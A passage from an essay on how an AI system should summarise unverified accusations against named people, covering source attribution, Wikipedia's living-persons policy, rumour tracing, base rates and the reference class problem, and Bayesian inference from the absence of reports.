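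A summary can also make the user take a claim more seriously. When Grok gave a clear verdict on a post, it judged the post true 51.4% of the time. These are one AI's verdicts on posts of every kind, but they are a reason not to treat everyone who asks "is this true?" as the victim of a hoax. If the bribery story came from a sworn statement by a former employee of the company, the voter should hear about it.

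Grok often leaves out the most useful part of a summary, the source. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of its answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and the rest gave a verdict with no support. "Reports suggest that the minister took money" doesn't attribute the claim, because the user can't tell whose reports they are.

### OpenAI's takeover example

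The closest thing to an official endorsement of attributed summaries is an example in OpenAI's Model Spec, in which a user asks why Acme Company wants to acquire XYZ Corporation. The answer that OpenAI approves combines reported reasons with the model's own guesses and ends by noting that neither company has confirmed anything. OpenAI marks the reply that "it's all just speculation at this point" as a violation, and though that reply may be accurate, the user learns nothing from it.

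The same objection to a dismissive reply applies in the minister's case, because a voter who hears that the bribery story is "all just speculation" still doesn't know who is speculating.

The rest of the Acme example is a poor guide to answering a question about an alleged bribe. Guessing what else Acme might want is ordinary business commentary, but suggesting that the minister might have needed money for an election campaign supplies a motive for a crime that may never have happened. The example's closing sentence, that no takeover has been announced, is informative because companies normally announce takeovers. Saying "the minister has not confirmed this" is not informative, since ministers don't announce bribes, and it sounds as though a confirmation might be coming.

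The Acme example is also about why a company wants something, while the user's question about the minister is about whether something happened at all. A closer match would be a user asking why the ministry chose this construction company. The system could then give the ministry's stated reasons and other bidders' criticisms, much as it would for Acme.

In this part of the Model Spec, OpenAI tells models to weigh how a wrong answer could harm the user, for example financially or physically. But if the bribery story is false, most of the harm falls on the minister. Wikipedia treats people and companies differently for a similar reason, and editors must immediately remove contentious claims about living people that lack good sources. Beutler Ink, a consultancy with an interest in the matter, complains in *Why Wikipedia Should Treat Company Articles More Like Biographies* that companies get no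 such protection. The difference it describes is real, though, and is a reason not to use an answer about Acme as a model for answers about people.

### Wikipedia's rules on living people

Wikipedia's biographies of living persons policy is a more useful guide, because volunteers apply it every day to accusations against real people. Wikipedia created it after a hoax. According to Edit History's *When does Wikipedia say "murder"?*, a Wikipedia article stated that a journalist "was thought to have been directly involved" in a notorious crime, and added, "Nothing was ever proven." This reads like a cautious summary of what people believed, but someone had made up the whole story, including the claim that anyone believed it.

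Under Wikipedia's policy, an editor who comes across gossip should ask whether the source is reliable, whether it presents the material as true, and whether the material, even if true, would be relevant to a disinterested article about the person. Editors may not use blogs or social media posts as sources about a living person unless that person wrote them. They also have to watch for circular reporting, in which a newspaper copies a claim from Wikipedia and an editor then cites the newspaper to support it.

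Editors include an allegation about a public figure only if several reliable third-party sources have documented it. In the policy's example, a politician denies having had an affair, but multiple major newspapers publish the allegation and a public scandal follows. The allegation then belongs in the article, but editors should write only that it was made, not that the affair took place, and they should include the denial.

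The rules are stricter for people who are not well known. Editors should include only what is relevant to why the person is known, and they must seriously consider leaving out any suggestion that the person committed a crime unless a court has convicted them. The policy also states that repeating a defamatory claim can itself lead to a lawsuit in many countries.

| Test | Minister | Piano teacher |
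|---|---|---|
| Is the source reliable? | No, it consists of anonymous accounts and an activist's blog | There is no published source |
| Would the claim be relevant to a disinterested article? | Yes, because it concerns conduct in office | No, because the teacher is not known for anything that would justify an article |
| Have several reliable third-party sources documented it? | No | No |
| Has a court convicted the person? | No, but this is not required for a public figure | No, which is a strong reason to leave it out |
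| Result | Leave it out | Leave it out |

Wikipedia's editors would therefore leave out both claims, which counts against having an AI system summarize the one about the minister. The best reply is that the chatbot's user has asked about the rumour, whereas an article would introduce it to readers who may only want to know the minister's party. Even on Wikipedia, editors can discuss whether to include an allegation. The policy suggests that they do this without repeating it, by linking to the page where it appears, saying that the page contains serious allegations, and asking whether the article should cover them.

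A system could use Wikipedia's test for anything it volunteers and a looser one for claims the user brings up. When a user asks for a profile of the minister, it would leave out the bribery story until serious newspapers had reported it. When a user asks about the bribes, it could summarize the story, because the claim is already public and concerns a public figure's conduct in office. It should not mention other rumours it finds, such as a post about the minister's marriage.

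If prosecutors charged the minister, the wording would matter more. Edit History explains that Wikipedia calls a killing a murder only after a conviction. One article about a man who had not been convicted used "murder" or a variant 51 times, always with a qualifier such as "accused of" or "alleged". Each sentence followed the rule, but readers might remember the repeated word better than the qualifiers, a possibility that experiments on innuendo have tested.

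### When a list looks like evidence

A summary that collects every allegation can create an impression that no single allegation would. Suppose a search on the minister turns up the bribery story, a complaint that the road opened late, an old quarrel about travel expenses, and a photograph of the minister at dinner with the company's director. A reader who sees these listed together will probably infer a pattern, though a late road and a dinner are weak evidence of bribery.

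The system can avoid much of this by answering only the question the user asked and organizing the summary by source, so that four allegations from one activist are shown as coming from one person. But the system shouldn't always play down numbers. If five former employees who had never met each signed a statement about payments to the minister, the number would be important evidence, and a summary that mentioned only "claims by former staff" would omit it.

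### Tracing a rumour to its first source

The number of sources for a claim matters only if they are independent. Axios' *We're waiting for AI models like they're Taylor Swift albums* (2026) gives a harmless example. The founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis theorized that Anthropic had already trained a model called Mythos 2 and was using it to train Mythos 3. About a day later, AI news accounts were sharing the rumour with siren emojis. The rumour then seemed to have plenty of sources, but they were all repeating one person's theory.

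Suppose a voter initially thinks the bribery claim is 5% likely to be true, and that a given source is three times as likely to make the accusation if it is true as if it is false. One such source should raise the voter's estimate to about 14%. A second that found out independently should raise it to 32%, and a third to 59%. If the second and third only copied the first, the estimate should stay at 14%, and seven more copies should not change it. For an anonymous account that risks nothing by posting, the ratio is probably much closer to one, so even the first post should barely change the voter's estimate.

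The system would trace the story about the minister by putting the posts and articles in date order and following their links and quotations backwards. Where there are no links, it can identify copies by their shared phrases and mistakes. If ten posts misspell the construction company's name in the same way, they probably have a common origin. Once the system has found the earliest version, it should check how the author could have known, and whether any later version adds something new, such as a document. The activist's blog would count as a second source only if the activist had, for example, spoken to someone at the company.

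Well-regarded newspapers copy each other too. Wikipedia's *Verifiable but not false* warns editors that five reliable sources repeating an incorrect fact don't justify repeating it. This problem often comes up when later reports have corrected the first accounts of an event. A system that ranks a claim by how many outlets carry it could easily repeat the early mistake, so it should look for later corrections.

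Tracing a rumour often fails because rumours begin in private messages that no search tool can read, and because people delete posts. When Wack and Warren looked up the posts in their sample in August 2026, six to eight months after users had asked about them, 11.5% were no longer available. The system should therefore say "the earliest version I found" rather than "the rumour began with", which it usually can't support.

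### Equal room for both sides

"Critics say that the minister took bribes, and the minister's office says that this is false" gives both sides equal space, so a reader could think the accusation is about as likely to be true as false. This is false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally well supported when they aren't. The accounts accusing the minister have published no evidence, and the denial adds little because a guilty minister would deny it just as an innocent one would. But the accusers have the burden of proof, so the summary should make clear that they haven't met it.

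OpenAI tells its models to give viewpoints attention in proportion to how widely they are accepted and the evidence for them. How much has been written for a view is a poor measure of either. An accuser can write a dozen long threads full of dates, sums of money and hotel names, while an innocent minister may have nothing to say except that none of it happened. A summary that reflected how much each side had written would consist almost entirely of the accusation.

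OpenAI also warns against "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view, which is another reason to lead with an audit that has cleared the minister. By the same principle, if bank records showed the payment, most of the answer should cover the records, with one sentence for a flat denial from the minister.

### Putting the facts first and last

Stating the facts both before and after a rumour can help keep it in proportion. Journalists call this format a "truth sandwich".

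The format is easiest to use when someone has refuted the claim, because the refutation can go both before and after it. With an unsupported claim, nobody knows the central fact, so saying "The minister is honest" would add another unsupported claim. The system can still open with the state of the evidence and close with what the public record does and doesn't show. It has to choose the opening fact carefully. "The ministry awarded the contract to this company" is true, but just before an allegation of bribery, it reads like the first step in proving the allegation.

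### A bad summary and a good one

Here is a bad summary of the minister's case:

> Multiple sources allege that the minister accepted payments from a construction company in return for a lucrative road contract. The story has attracted attention for months. The minister denies any wrongdoing, and the allegations have not been proven.

A better one might read:

> I found no document, named witness or official finding that supports this story. The earliest version I found is a March post from an anonymous account, claiming that a construction company paid the minister for a road contract. Other anonymous accounts and an opposition activist's blog have repeated the story without adding evidence. The minister's office says the story is false. Public records show that the company won the contract. They show no payment to the minister, but a bribe would be unlikely to appear in them.

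The bad summary misleads even though it uses "allege", includes the denial, and ends with a disclaimer. "Multiple sources" turns one post and its copies into several witnesses, "lucrative" suggests a motive, and "have not been proven" sounds as though someone is working on the proof. It also omits what matters most to a voter, that the accusers are anonymous and have produced no evidence. Someone who invented a story and posted it from ten accounts could get a summary like this one, whereas the better version would describe that person as an anonymous account with no evidence.

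The better version is also less likely to mislead when someone shares only part of it, because the accusation and its source, an anonymous account, appear in the same sentence. The facts should be the same whether the user admires the minister or writes "I always knew that crook was on the take". OpenAI requires this of its models, which may acknowledge a user's opinion but may not change the facts to suit it.

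The system can't write a good summary of the claim about the piano teacher because its only source is the parent who asked. "A parent alleges that the teacher stole from the school" would only repeat the parent's question in more official language. But the parent can trace the claim in a way a search tool can't, by asking whoever told them whether that person saw anything firsthand or heard it from somebody else. The system can suggest this without repeating the accusation.

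## The case for giving base rates

A voter who learns that the bribery story began with an anonymous account may still not know how often such stories turn out to be true. A base-rate answer gives the voter a figure to start from, such as that courts have convicted 4 in 200 ministers of taking bribes since 1990. (All the figures about politicians here are invented.) People are bad at supplying such figures themselves, and the best forecasters routinely look for them.

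### How people neglect base rates

In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972), Kahneman and Tversky argued that people predict by resemblance. They judge how well a case fits their picture of an outcome, and pay little or no attention to how common that outcome is. Kahneman, Slovic and Tversky's *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which people read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn from a pool of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the chance that each sketch described an engineer. Some participants believed the pool held 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others believed the reverse. Both groups gave much the same estimates, although the odds should have been more than five times as high in the first group.

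People can easily make this mistake with rumours. A story about bribes seems to fit a minister who wears expensive watches and dines with builders, because such a minister matches many people's idea of a corrupt politician, though plenty of honest ministers may also own expensive watches.

Even good evidence can mislead someone who ignores the base rate. In a well-known puzzle, a cab hits someone at night and drives off. In the city, 85% of cabs are blue and 15% are green. A witness says the cab was green, and tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. Many people conclude the cab was 80% likely to be green. But in 100 such accidents, the witness would correctly identify 12 of the 15 green cabs and also call 17 of the 85 blue ones green. So when the witness says the cab was green, it was green in only 12 of 29 cases, or 41%.

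### What good forecasters do

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues studied forecasting in tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, where thousands of people estimated the probability of events such as a missile test or a change of government. For *Developing expert political judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues gave randomly chosen forecasters less than an hour of training on base rates and other topics. The trained forecasters did better than the untrained ones in all four years, by between 6% and 12%.

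In the fourth year, trained forecasters also ticked boxes to show how they had reasoned. When they said they had used comparison classes, meaning groups of similar past cases, their average error score was 0.17, compared with 0.49 in the untrained group. We can't attribute that whole gap to the training, because forecasters may have used comparison classes mainly where good ones were available.

People's reports of their own reasoning are also unreliable, so Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, trained software to detect comparison classes in forecasters' written explanations. The top forecasters used more comparison classes. One question was whether North Korea would launch a missile of medium or longer range in summer 2019. One forecaster speculated about its leader's need for attention, and another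 noted that the last known such launch had been in 2017. Karvetski and colleagues would usually favor the second approach, but they accept that a shrewd reading of an unusual person sometimes beats a crude comparison class.

There is also evidence that replacing numbers with vaguer words loses information. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, rounded 888,328 forecasts from these tournaments into the categories that common expressions imply, such as three levels of confidence (low, moderate and high) or the seven categories in the standard vocabulary of US intelligence analysts. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate. A fact-checker's "unproven" is even less precise, since it covers both a story with a 1% chance of being true and one with a 60% chance, which a voter should treat very differently.

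This evidence applies only partly to rumours. The tournament questions had clear answers within about a year, but nobody may ever find out whether the minister took a bribe, so a system that puts numbers on rumours gets little feedback. The forecasters also based their estimates on everything they knew about a question, and a base rate is only the starting point for such an estimate.

### Two rates that sound alike

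"How common is bribery among politicians?" and "How often are accusations of bribery true?" are different questions, but people easily confuse their answers.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 senior politicians have taken bribes, and that anonymous accounts accuse 20 of those 50 and 80 of the 950 honest ones. A politician picked at random then has a 5% chance of having taken bribes, and an accused politician has a 20% chance. If the accounts chose their targets at random, both rates would be 5%. If a corrupt party ran the accounts and aimed them at honest reformers, the rate among the accused could be below 5%.

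The rate at which accusations prove true is closer to what the voter wants to know, but it is harder to find because somebody has to establish which accusations were true. It also already takes the accusation into account, so a voter who hears "20%" and raises it because anonymous accounts have accused the minister is counting the accusation twice.

### Why false-report rates vary

Researchers have tried harder to measure the truth of sexual assault reports than of any other kind of accusation. *False Allegations of Sexual Assault* (Lisak, Gardinier and colleagues, 2010) classified all 136 reports that a university police department in the north-eastern United States received over ten years.

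| Outcome | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| False: a thorough investigation found evidence that no assault took place | 8 | 6% |
| Did not proceed, for example because evidence was insufficient or the victim withdrew | 61 | 45% |
| Proceeded to a referral for prosecution or discipline, or to other action by the university | 48 | 35% |
| Too little information to classify | 19 | 14% |

Investigators found 6% of the reports to be false. Not all of the other 94% were confirmed as true, because 80 of the 136 reports neither proceeded nor turned out to be demonstrably false. Leaving those 80 out would raise the false share to 8 of 56, or 14%, and counting them all as false would raise it to 65%. The 65% figure is absurd as an estimate, since reports of real assaults often stall, but the false share clearly depends heavily on how the unresolved cases are counted.

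The rate also depends on how "false" is defined. In a British study that Lisak and colleagues review, police classed 8.2% of 2,643 rape reports as false, but only 2.5% met the police's own rules for using that label. In Philadelphia, police called 15% of 709 reports "unfounded", while social workers classed only 3% as false. American police use "unfounded" both for false reports and for truthful reports of incidents that don't meet the legal definition of the crime, which differs from how English schools and Voice of San Diego use the word.

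In their meta-analysis *Assessing Police Classifications of Sexual Assault Reports* (2016), Ferguson and Malouff pooled seven studies and put the rate of confirmed false reports at 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.9%). They state that the total would be higher if it included equivocal cases. In *A false consensus* (2024), a submission to an Australian law reform inquiry, Papadimitriou and Nankivell complain that public bodies and the national broadcaster dropped this caveat and cited the 5% as proof that nearly all allegations are true. They see little doubt that most allegations are true, but they consider the real rate of false ones unknown, and probably unknowable. Lisak and colleagues emphasize that the research contradicts the common stereotype that false reports are widespread, and that this stereotype discourages victims from going to the police.

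An AI can give a base rate and its limits in one answer. If a user asks how often sexual assault reports are false, it could say, "Studies have found that about 5% of sexual assault reports to police are confirmed as false. Many others end without a clear finding, so the true share is unknown and may be higher." It shouldn't conclude that the other 95% are true or that the unresolved reports are lies.

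An AI also shouldn't apply the figure to a rumour, because Ferguson and Malouff cover only claims made to the police. Someone who reports a crime usually has to give a name and answer questions, and can face charges for lying, while someone who posts an anonymous account risks very little.

The conviction rate for ministers also leaves out any who took bribes but weren't convicted, so at least 4 in 200 took bribes, provided the convictions were sound.

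### The reference class problem

It can be difficult to choose a reference class, which philosophers call the reference class problem. A system asked about the minister could justify using any of these three classes.

| Reference class | Convicted of taking bribes (illustrative) | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All ministers since 1990 | 4 of 200 | 2% |
| Ministers who awarded road contracts | 3 of 15 | 20% |
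| Politicians accused of bribery only by anonymous accounts | 3 of 300 | 1% |

The first class contains everyone who has held the same kind of office. The second contains the ministers who had the opportunity the rumour describes. The third contains people who faced the same kind of accusation, and its rate could be low because the accounts that make such accusations accuse almost everybody or because courts haven't yet dealt with recent cases. The minister belongs to all three, and the highest rate is twenty times the lowest.

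The members of the narrowest class have the most in common with the minister, but there are few of them, so the rate is imprecise. With 3 convictions among 15 ministers, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 45%, and one more conviction would raise the rate from 20% to 27%. If the system narrows the class further, to ministers from this party who awarded road contracts to this company, the class may contain only this minister, and the system would need to know the answer to the user's question to calculate the rate.

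*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that treating a probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency doesn't avoid the reference class problem. It draws on the philosopher Alan Hájek, who showed in 2007 that the problem arises however one interprets probability. A system that says "I'm 2% confident that the minister took bribes" still has to explain why it started from all ministers.

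*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual. AI companies may want to use such tools because their systems answer huge numbers of questions. If a company could ever find out who had taken bribes, it could check whether about 2% of the people to whom its system gave a 2% probability had done so. Even a perfect result would not show that 2% was the right figure for this minister.

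The system should never present a single base rate as the only possible one. It can name the reference class it used and explain why it chose it. If another reasonable class would give a very different rate, the system should give that rate too. If the rates range from 1% to 20%, it may have to conclude that the available statistics don't narrow the matter down very much.

### Why the user is asking

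Even when the reference class is well chosen, the people users ask about are not a random sample of it. A voter asks about a particular minister because of a rumour, a news story or something a friend said, and these may be more common when a minister is corrupt.

Suppose users ask about 3 of the 4 convicted ministers and 27 of the other 196. The conviction rate among the ministers they ask about is then 3 in 30, or 10%, which is five times the 2% rate for all ministers. But users might instead ask about the ministers who are on television most, and the rate could then stay close to 2%. A political campaign could also prompt thousands of questions about an honest minister. The system usually can't determine from a question why the user asked it.

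The selection effect could be even stronger for the piano teacher. Hardly anyone asks an AI system whether a particular piano teacher is a thief unless something has happened, though that may be only a quarrel over fees. The overall rate of theft among music teachers, if anyone had measured it, would not reflect this selection.

### Can statistics justify a belief about one person?

Some philosophers object to applying base rates to individuals, even when the reference class is clear and the rate is high. L. Jonathan Cohen made the objection famous with the case of the gatecrashers. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) discusses a version in which a thousand people attend an event at a stadium but only ten bought tickets. John attended, so he is 99% likely to have got in without paying. It seems wrong to convict him on that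 figure alone, but a video of him climbing the fence would be enough, even if it were no more reliable than the statistic.

Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a court needs individualized evidence, meaning evidence causally connected to what the accused did. The video shows John on the fence because he climbed it, whereas the number of unsold tickets has almost nothing to do with him. Enoch and colleagues reject the theory of knowledge behind this account and explain the difference by what they call sensitivity. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. If John had bought a ticket, there would probably be no video of him on the fence, but the statistic would be the same, so a court relying on it would still convict him.

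A base-rate answer about the minister fails this test. The system would answer "4 of 200" whether or not the minister took the money, and would give the same answer about every other minister. A record of a bank transfer from the construction company would pass, because it probably wouldn't exist if the company had paid nothing.

Enoch and colleagues explain the intuition but deny that courts should follow it for its own sake. They ask readers to choose between two legal systems for their own children, one that convicts people only on the philosophically better kind of evidence and one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be perverse. They distrust statistical evidence because of its effect on incentives. If a court will convict John because of what the crowd did, he gains nothing by buying a ticket.

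This argument applies to politics too. If voters judged every minister who awards road contracts by the record of earlier ministers, an honest one would get no credit for refusing a bribe.

### The reply that all evidence is statistical

People who think we only ever have probabilities reply that individualized evidence is statistical too. Enoch and colleagues give the example of a bus that causes harm. If a company owns 70% of the buses in the area, courts typically won't find it liable on its market share alone, but they will accept an eyewitness who is right 70% of the time. Both kinds of evidence would be wrong about 30 of every 100 buses. On this view, a court that accepts one and rejects the other is responding to how the evidence feels, and it will make more mistakes by rejecting good evidence.

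A chatbot user also needs knowledge less than a court does, because the user often just has to decide what to do. Enoch and colleagues accept that statistics can make an action rational, such as avoiding sandwiches from a deli with a bad record. A journalist with time to examine only one ministry's accounts could reasonably start with the one where past ministers took the most bribes, without accusing the current minister of anything.

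The two sides are closer than they look. Enoch and colleagues mention the philosopher Mark Schroeder's suggestion that statistics can support a degree of confidence but not an outright belief. An AI system can follow this rule. It can say that 20% of a group were convicted, and the user can be more or less suspicious as a result, but neither should conclude from the figure that the minister is corrupt, or from a rate of 2% that the minister is innocent.

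The reply is much weaker if the system could find better evidence than a base rate. A user who hears only "4 of 200" does not learn that the minister's accusers are anonymous, that an audit traced the money, or that the newspapers have reported nothing, and any of these facts could matter more.

### Ethnicity, religion and similar traits

Suppose the minister belongs to an ethnic minority, and courts have convicted 3% of officials from that minority of corruption, compared with 1% of other officials. Someone who cares only about accuracy might want the system to use the higher rate.

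There are practical reasons not to use the minister's ethnicity. The gap in convictions may reflect whom the police chose to investigate rather than who took bribes. The system also has much more relevant information about the minister, such as who controlled the road contract, and once it accounts for that, ethnicity may not improve the prediction. Even if the gap were real, 97% of the minority's officials would have no such conviction, and all of them would get the worse answer.

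The moral objection applies even when the statistics are right. Rima Basu argues that a belief can itself wrong the person it is about, and that racist beliefs do so even when the evidence seems to support them. Sarah Moss argues that we often have a moral duty to keep in mind that a person may be an exception to a generalization about their group. Someone who keeps this in mind can't draw a conclusion about one member from the group's rate alone.

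The same reasoning doesn't rule out giving rates for ministers, because people choose to become ministers and the office gives them power that the public has a right to scrutinize. Nobody chooses their ethnicity, and few people choose a religion to gain power over contracts. The incentive problem is also worse for rates by ethnicity, because an official can stay away from contracts but can't leave an ethnic group. Enoch and colleagues, who give accuracy great weight in law, accept that other considerations may outweigh it in some cases of profiling.

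A system should not use rates by ethnicity, religion or similar traits to answer a question about a particular person, even if the user asks for them. But if a user asks a general question about published research, such as whether conviction rates differ between groups, the system can report the figures, who compiled them, and what they leave out, without applying them to any individual.

### Where a base rate helps

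Base rates are most useful when the user asks about a type of claim. A user who asks "How often do anonymous accusations against politicians lead to charges?" has already specified the reference class, so the system doesn't have to choose one, and no individual's reputation depends on the answer. The system can say how many accusations researchers followed, for how long, and how many they never resolved. If no such study exists, it should say so rather than make up a percentage.

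Base rates also help when the evidence about a named person is a test or search that often gives false alarms. Suppose a newspaper reports that fraud-detection software flagged the minister's bank account. The software flags 90% of corrupt officials and 5% of honest ones, and 2% of officials are corrupt. Among 10,000 officials, it would flag 180 corrupt ones and 490 honest ones, so a flagged official would be corrupt about 27% of the time. Without the base rate, a reader could easily think the flag nearly proves the minister is corrupt.

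A base rate can also correct an extreme assumption. If a voter writes "they're all on the take, so this one must be too", the system can reply that courts have convicted 4 of the last 200 ministers, that others may not have been caught, and that neither point shows whether this minister took bribes.

Quoting a rate of theft among employees would be a mistake in the piano teacher's case. The parent would learn nothing about the teacher, and the figure would make an unsupported suspicion look like a calculation. But the parent might ask why music teachers leave in the middle of a term. If the system can find figures on staff turnover, they may show that most teachers leave because of a move, an illness or another job. The parent would then have several ordinary explanations to consider before repeating the story.

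## How much a lack of reports shows

A base rate gives the voter a starting estimate of how likely the bribery claim is to be true. If a search then finds no credible report, the voter should lower that estimate. How much to lower it depends mainly on whether a report would exist by now if the minister had taken the money.

The calculation needs four numbers:

- p is the prior, the probability that the claim is true as the voter estimates it before the search.
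- d is the coverage, the probability that a credible source would have reported the claim by now if it were true.
- f is the probability that a credible source would have reported the claim by now even though it is false. Good sources make mistakes, so this isn't zero. Pedersen and Kallestrup (2013), in *The epistemology of absence-based inference*, give the example of an obituary that Der Spiegel published online in 2012 for a former US president who was still alive.
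- r is the search recall, the probability that the AI finds a report that exists.

### Deriving the rule

If the claim is true, a report exists with probability d, and the system finds it with probability r. The search therefore succeeds with probability rd and comes up empty with probability 1 − rd. The chance that the claim is true *and* the search finds nothing is p(1 − rd). By the same steps, the chance that the claim is false and the search finds nothing is (1 − p)(1 − rf). An empty search can't happen in any other way, so the probability that the claim is true, once the search has found nothing, is

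p(1 − rd) / [p(1 − rd) + (1 − p)(1 − rf)]

This is an application of Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

For the minister, suppose the prior is 5%, coverage is 80%, f is 2% and recall is perfect. These inputs, like all the others in this section, are illustrative. Among 10,000 such claims, the numbers would be as follows.

| | Claim true | Claim false | Total |
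|---|---|---|---|
| Credible report exists | 400 | 190 | 590 |
| No credible report | 100 | 9,310 | 9,410 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The claim is true in 100 of the 9,410 cases without a report, so the voter should go from 5% to about 1.1%.

If coverage for the piano teacher is only 5%, because no newspaper regularly reports on music schools, and the other inputs stay the same, credible sources would report 25 of the 500 true claims and miss 475. The claim would then be true in 475 of the 9,785 cases without a report, or about 4.9%, so a parent who started at 5% would learn almost nothing from the search. An f of 2% is probably too high here, since papers that ignore music schools won't print many false stories about them either, but setting f to zero only lowers the result to 4.8%.

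The prior has to be an estimate from before the search. If someone worked out that 5% of rumours *that no newspaper has confirmed* are true, that figure would already account for the newspapers' silence, and using it in the formula would count the silence twice.

### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time in the minister's case.

| Change | Probability after finding nothing |
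|---|---|
| None | 1.1% |
| Coverage of 95% instead of 80% | 0.3% |
| Coverage of 30% instead of 80% | 3.6% |
| Recall of 60% instead of 100% | 2.7% |
| f of 10% instead of 2% | 1.2% |
| Prior of 20% instead of 5% | 4.9% |

How much a lack of reports shows depends heavily on coverage and recall, and hardly at all on the rate of false reports. Coverage and recall enter the formula for true claims only as a product, so a report that the system misses helps the voter no more than one that nobody wrote. Poor recall therefore limits what good coverage can do. Even if newspapers were certain to expose a real bribe, finding no report with a system that has 60% recall could lower the voter's estimate only to 2.1%.

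The prior affects the final probability but not how strongly the lack of reports counts as evidence. A voter who starts at 20% ends at 4.9%, the same figure as in the piano teacher's case, although the voter learned a lot from the search and the parent learned almost nothing. An answer that gives only the final percentage would not show this difference.

Coverage is also the hardest input to estimate. The 80% figure for the minister is probably too high, because people who pay and take bribes try to hide it, and nobody can count the bribes that never come to light. A researcher could look at bribes that emerged in some other way, such as a confession years later, and check how many had already been in the newspapers, but even those bribes may be easier to detect than the rest. A system should therefore tell the voter only whether a report would be likely if the story were true, not that the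 probability is 1.1%.

### Is it a fallacy to argue from silence?

"Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" is a popular slogan, and textbooks of informal logic list the argument from ignorance as a fallacy. An example is arguing that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't.

*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives a short proof that the slogan is wrong as a claim about probability. The estimate before a search must equal the average of the estimates that could follow it, weighted by the probability of each result. In the minister's case, a credible report would raise the voter's estimate from 5% to 68%, and an empty search would lower it to 1.1%. The probabilities of these results are 5.9% and 94.1%, so the weighted average is 5%. If finding a report would raise the estimate, an empty search must lower it, and is therefore always some evidence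 against the claim.

The proof doesn't establish how strong that evidence is, and it can be very weak. Yudkowsky gives the example of fossils, which form so rarely that a gap in the record is little evidence against a species having existed. The philosopher Elliott Sober also used missing fossils as a central example in a 2009 article that analysed the slogan in terms of probabilities. Gossip about a music school also rarely reaches the newspapers, so a lack of reports there is little evidence against it.

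Psychologists studying which arguments people find convincing reached a similar view. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, argued that the textbook examples are weak because of their content, and that other arguments of the same form are good. "This drug is safe, because no one has found any side effects" is a reasonable argument if people have tested the drug properly. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005), the strength of such an argument depends on the prior, the test's sensitivity (how often it detects a toxic drug) and its selectivity (how often it clears a harmless one). The formula matches the one above, with rd as the sensitivity of a news search and 1 − rf as its selectivity.

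Hahn and colleagues also explain why some sources support much firmer conclusions from silence than others. If a timetable doesn't list Hatfield among a train's stops, the train doesn't stop there, because a timetable is supposed to list every stop. Philosophers call such a source epistemically closed. Closure comes in degrees. If a colleague hasn't said that he will miss the staff picnic, that means little before anyone has replied to the invitation, but a lot once everyone has. In one of their experiments, 72 students judged arguments based on a timetable, a library catalogue, a patient's medical notes, or a newspaper archive that might mention a secret treaty. Their ratings varied considerably with the source, and they drew firmer conclusions from timetables than from newspapers.

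An AI system should look for sources that are meant to be complete, as a timetable is. Suppose the minister's country publishes a register of all corruption convictions, and a conviction would appear in it 99% of the time. If the AI system had put the chance that the minister has been convicted at 5%, not finding the minister's name should lower it to about 0.05%. The missing name is much weaker evidence that the minister never took a bribe, since some people who take bribes are never convicted.

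This account also challenges the appeal to the burden of proof that fact-checkers rely on. Hahn and colleagues argue that saying someone has "shifted the burden of proof" labels an argument as weak without explaining why it is weak. The argument for ghosts fails because our tests would be bad at detecting ghosts and because ghosts are unlikely to begin with.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects that probability doesn't capture how scientists use missing evidence. Geologists who study the distant past rarely expect to find evidence of any particular event, yet they still argue from its absence. Brewer argues that they do this because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. The objection does little to undermine the formula, which gives weak evidence little weight.

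### When would you have heard?

The philosopher Sanford Goldberg examines the everyday version of this reasoning in the chapter *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011). Bayruns García gives an example in *How Racial Injustice Undermines News Sources and News-Based Inferences*. A woman in Manhattan overhears that Canada has declared war on the United States, and she rejects the claim because she would have read about it in the newspapers if it were true.

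Goldberg sets out five conditions for this to be a reliable way of forming beliefs. The first three are that some source must be inclined to report on such matters, must reliably uncover and publish them, and must have had enough time to do so. Fourth, the source must have reported nothing. Fifth, the person must be someone who would have come across a report if there were one. Pedersen and Kallestrup combine the first three conditions into one, which corresponds to coverage in the formula. The fifth corresponds to recall, except that a chatbot user depends on the system to come across the report and pass it on.

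To have a *justified* belief, according to Goldberg, the person must also be sensitive to the social conditions that make good coverage likely. The woman in Manhattan knows roughly how newspapers cover wars. A user who asks about a minister in a distant country may know nothing about its press, so the system has to supply that knowledge.

A lack of reports is stronger evidence against a claim if someone has looked for support and found none, but it is still some evidence if nobody has looked. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Zvi's Law of No Evidence* points out that people might have run into Bigfoot by accident even if nobody was looking for him.

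Suppose that a newspaper investigating the road contract has a 90% chance of exposing a real bribe, and that a bribe nobody investigates still has a 10% chance of coming out by accident. If the voter knows that a newspaper has investigated and published nothing incriminating, the estimate should fall from 5% to 0.5%. If the voter knows that no newspaper has investigated, it should fall only to 4.5%. Assuming an 80% chance that a real bribe would have been reported therefore means assuming a seven-in-eight chance that a newspaper has investigated. An editor's statement that the paper went through the contract and found nothing could be more useful to the voter than a much wider search.

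### Where coverage fails

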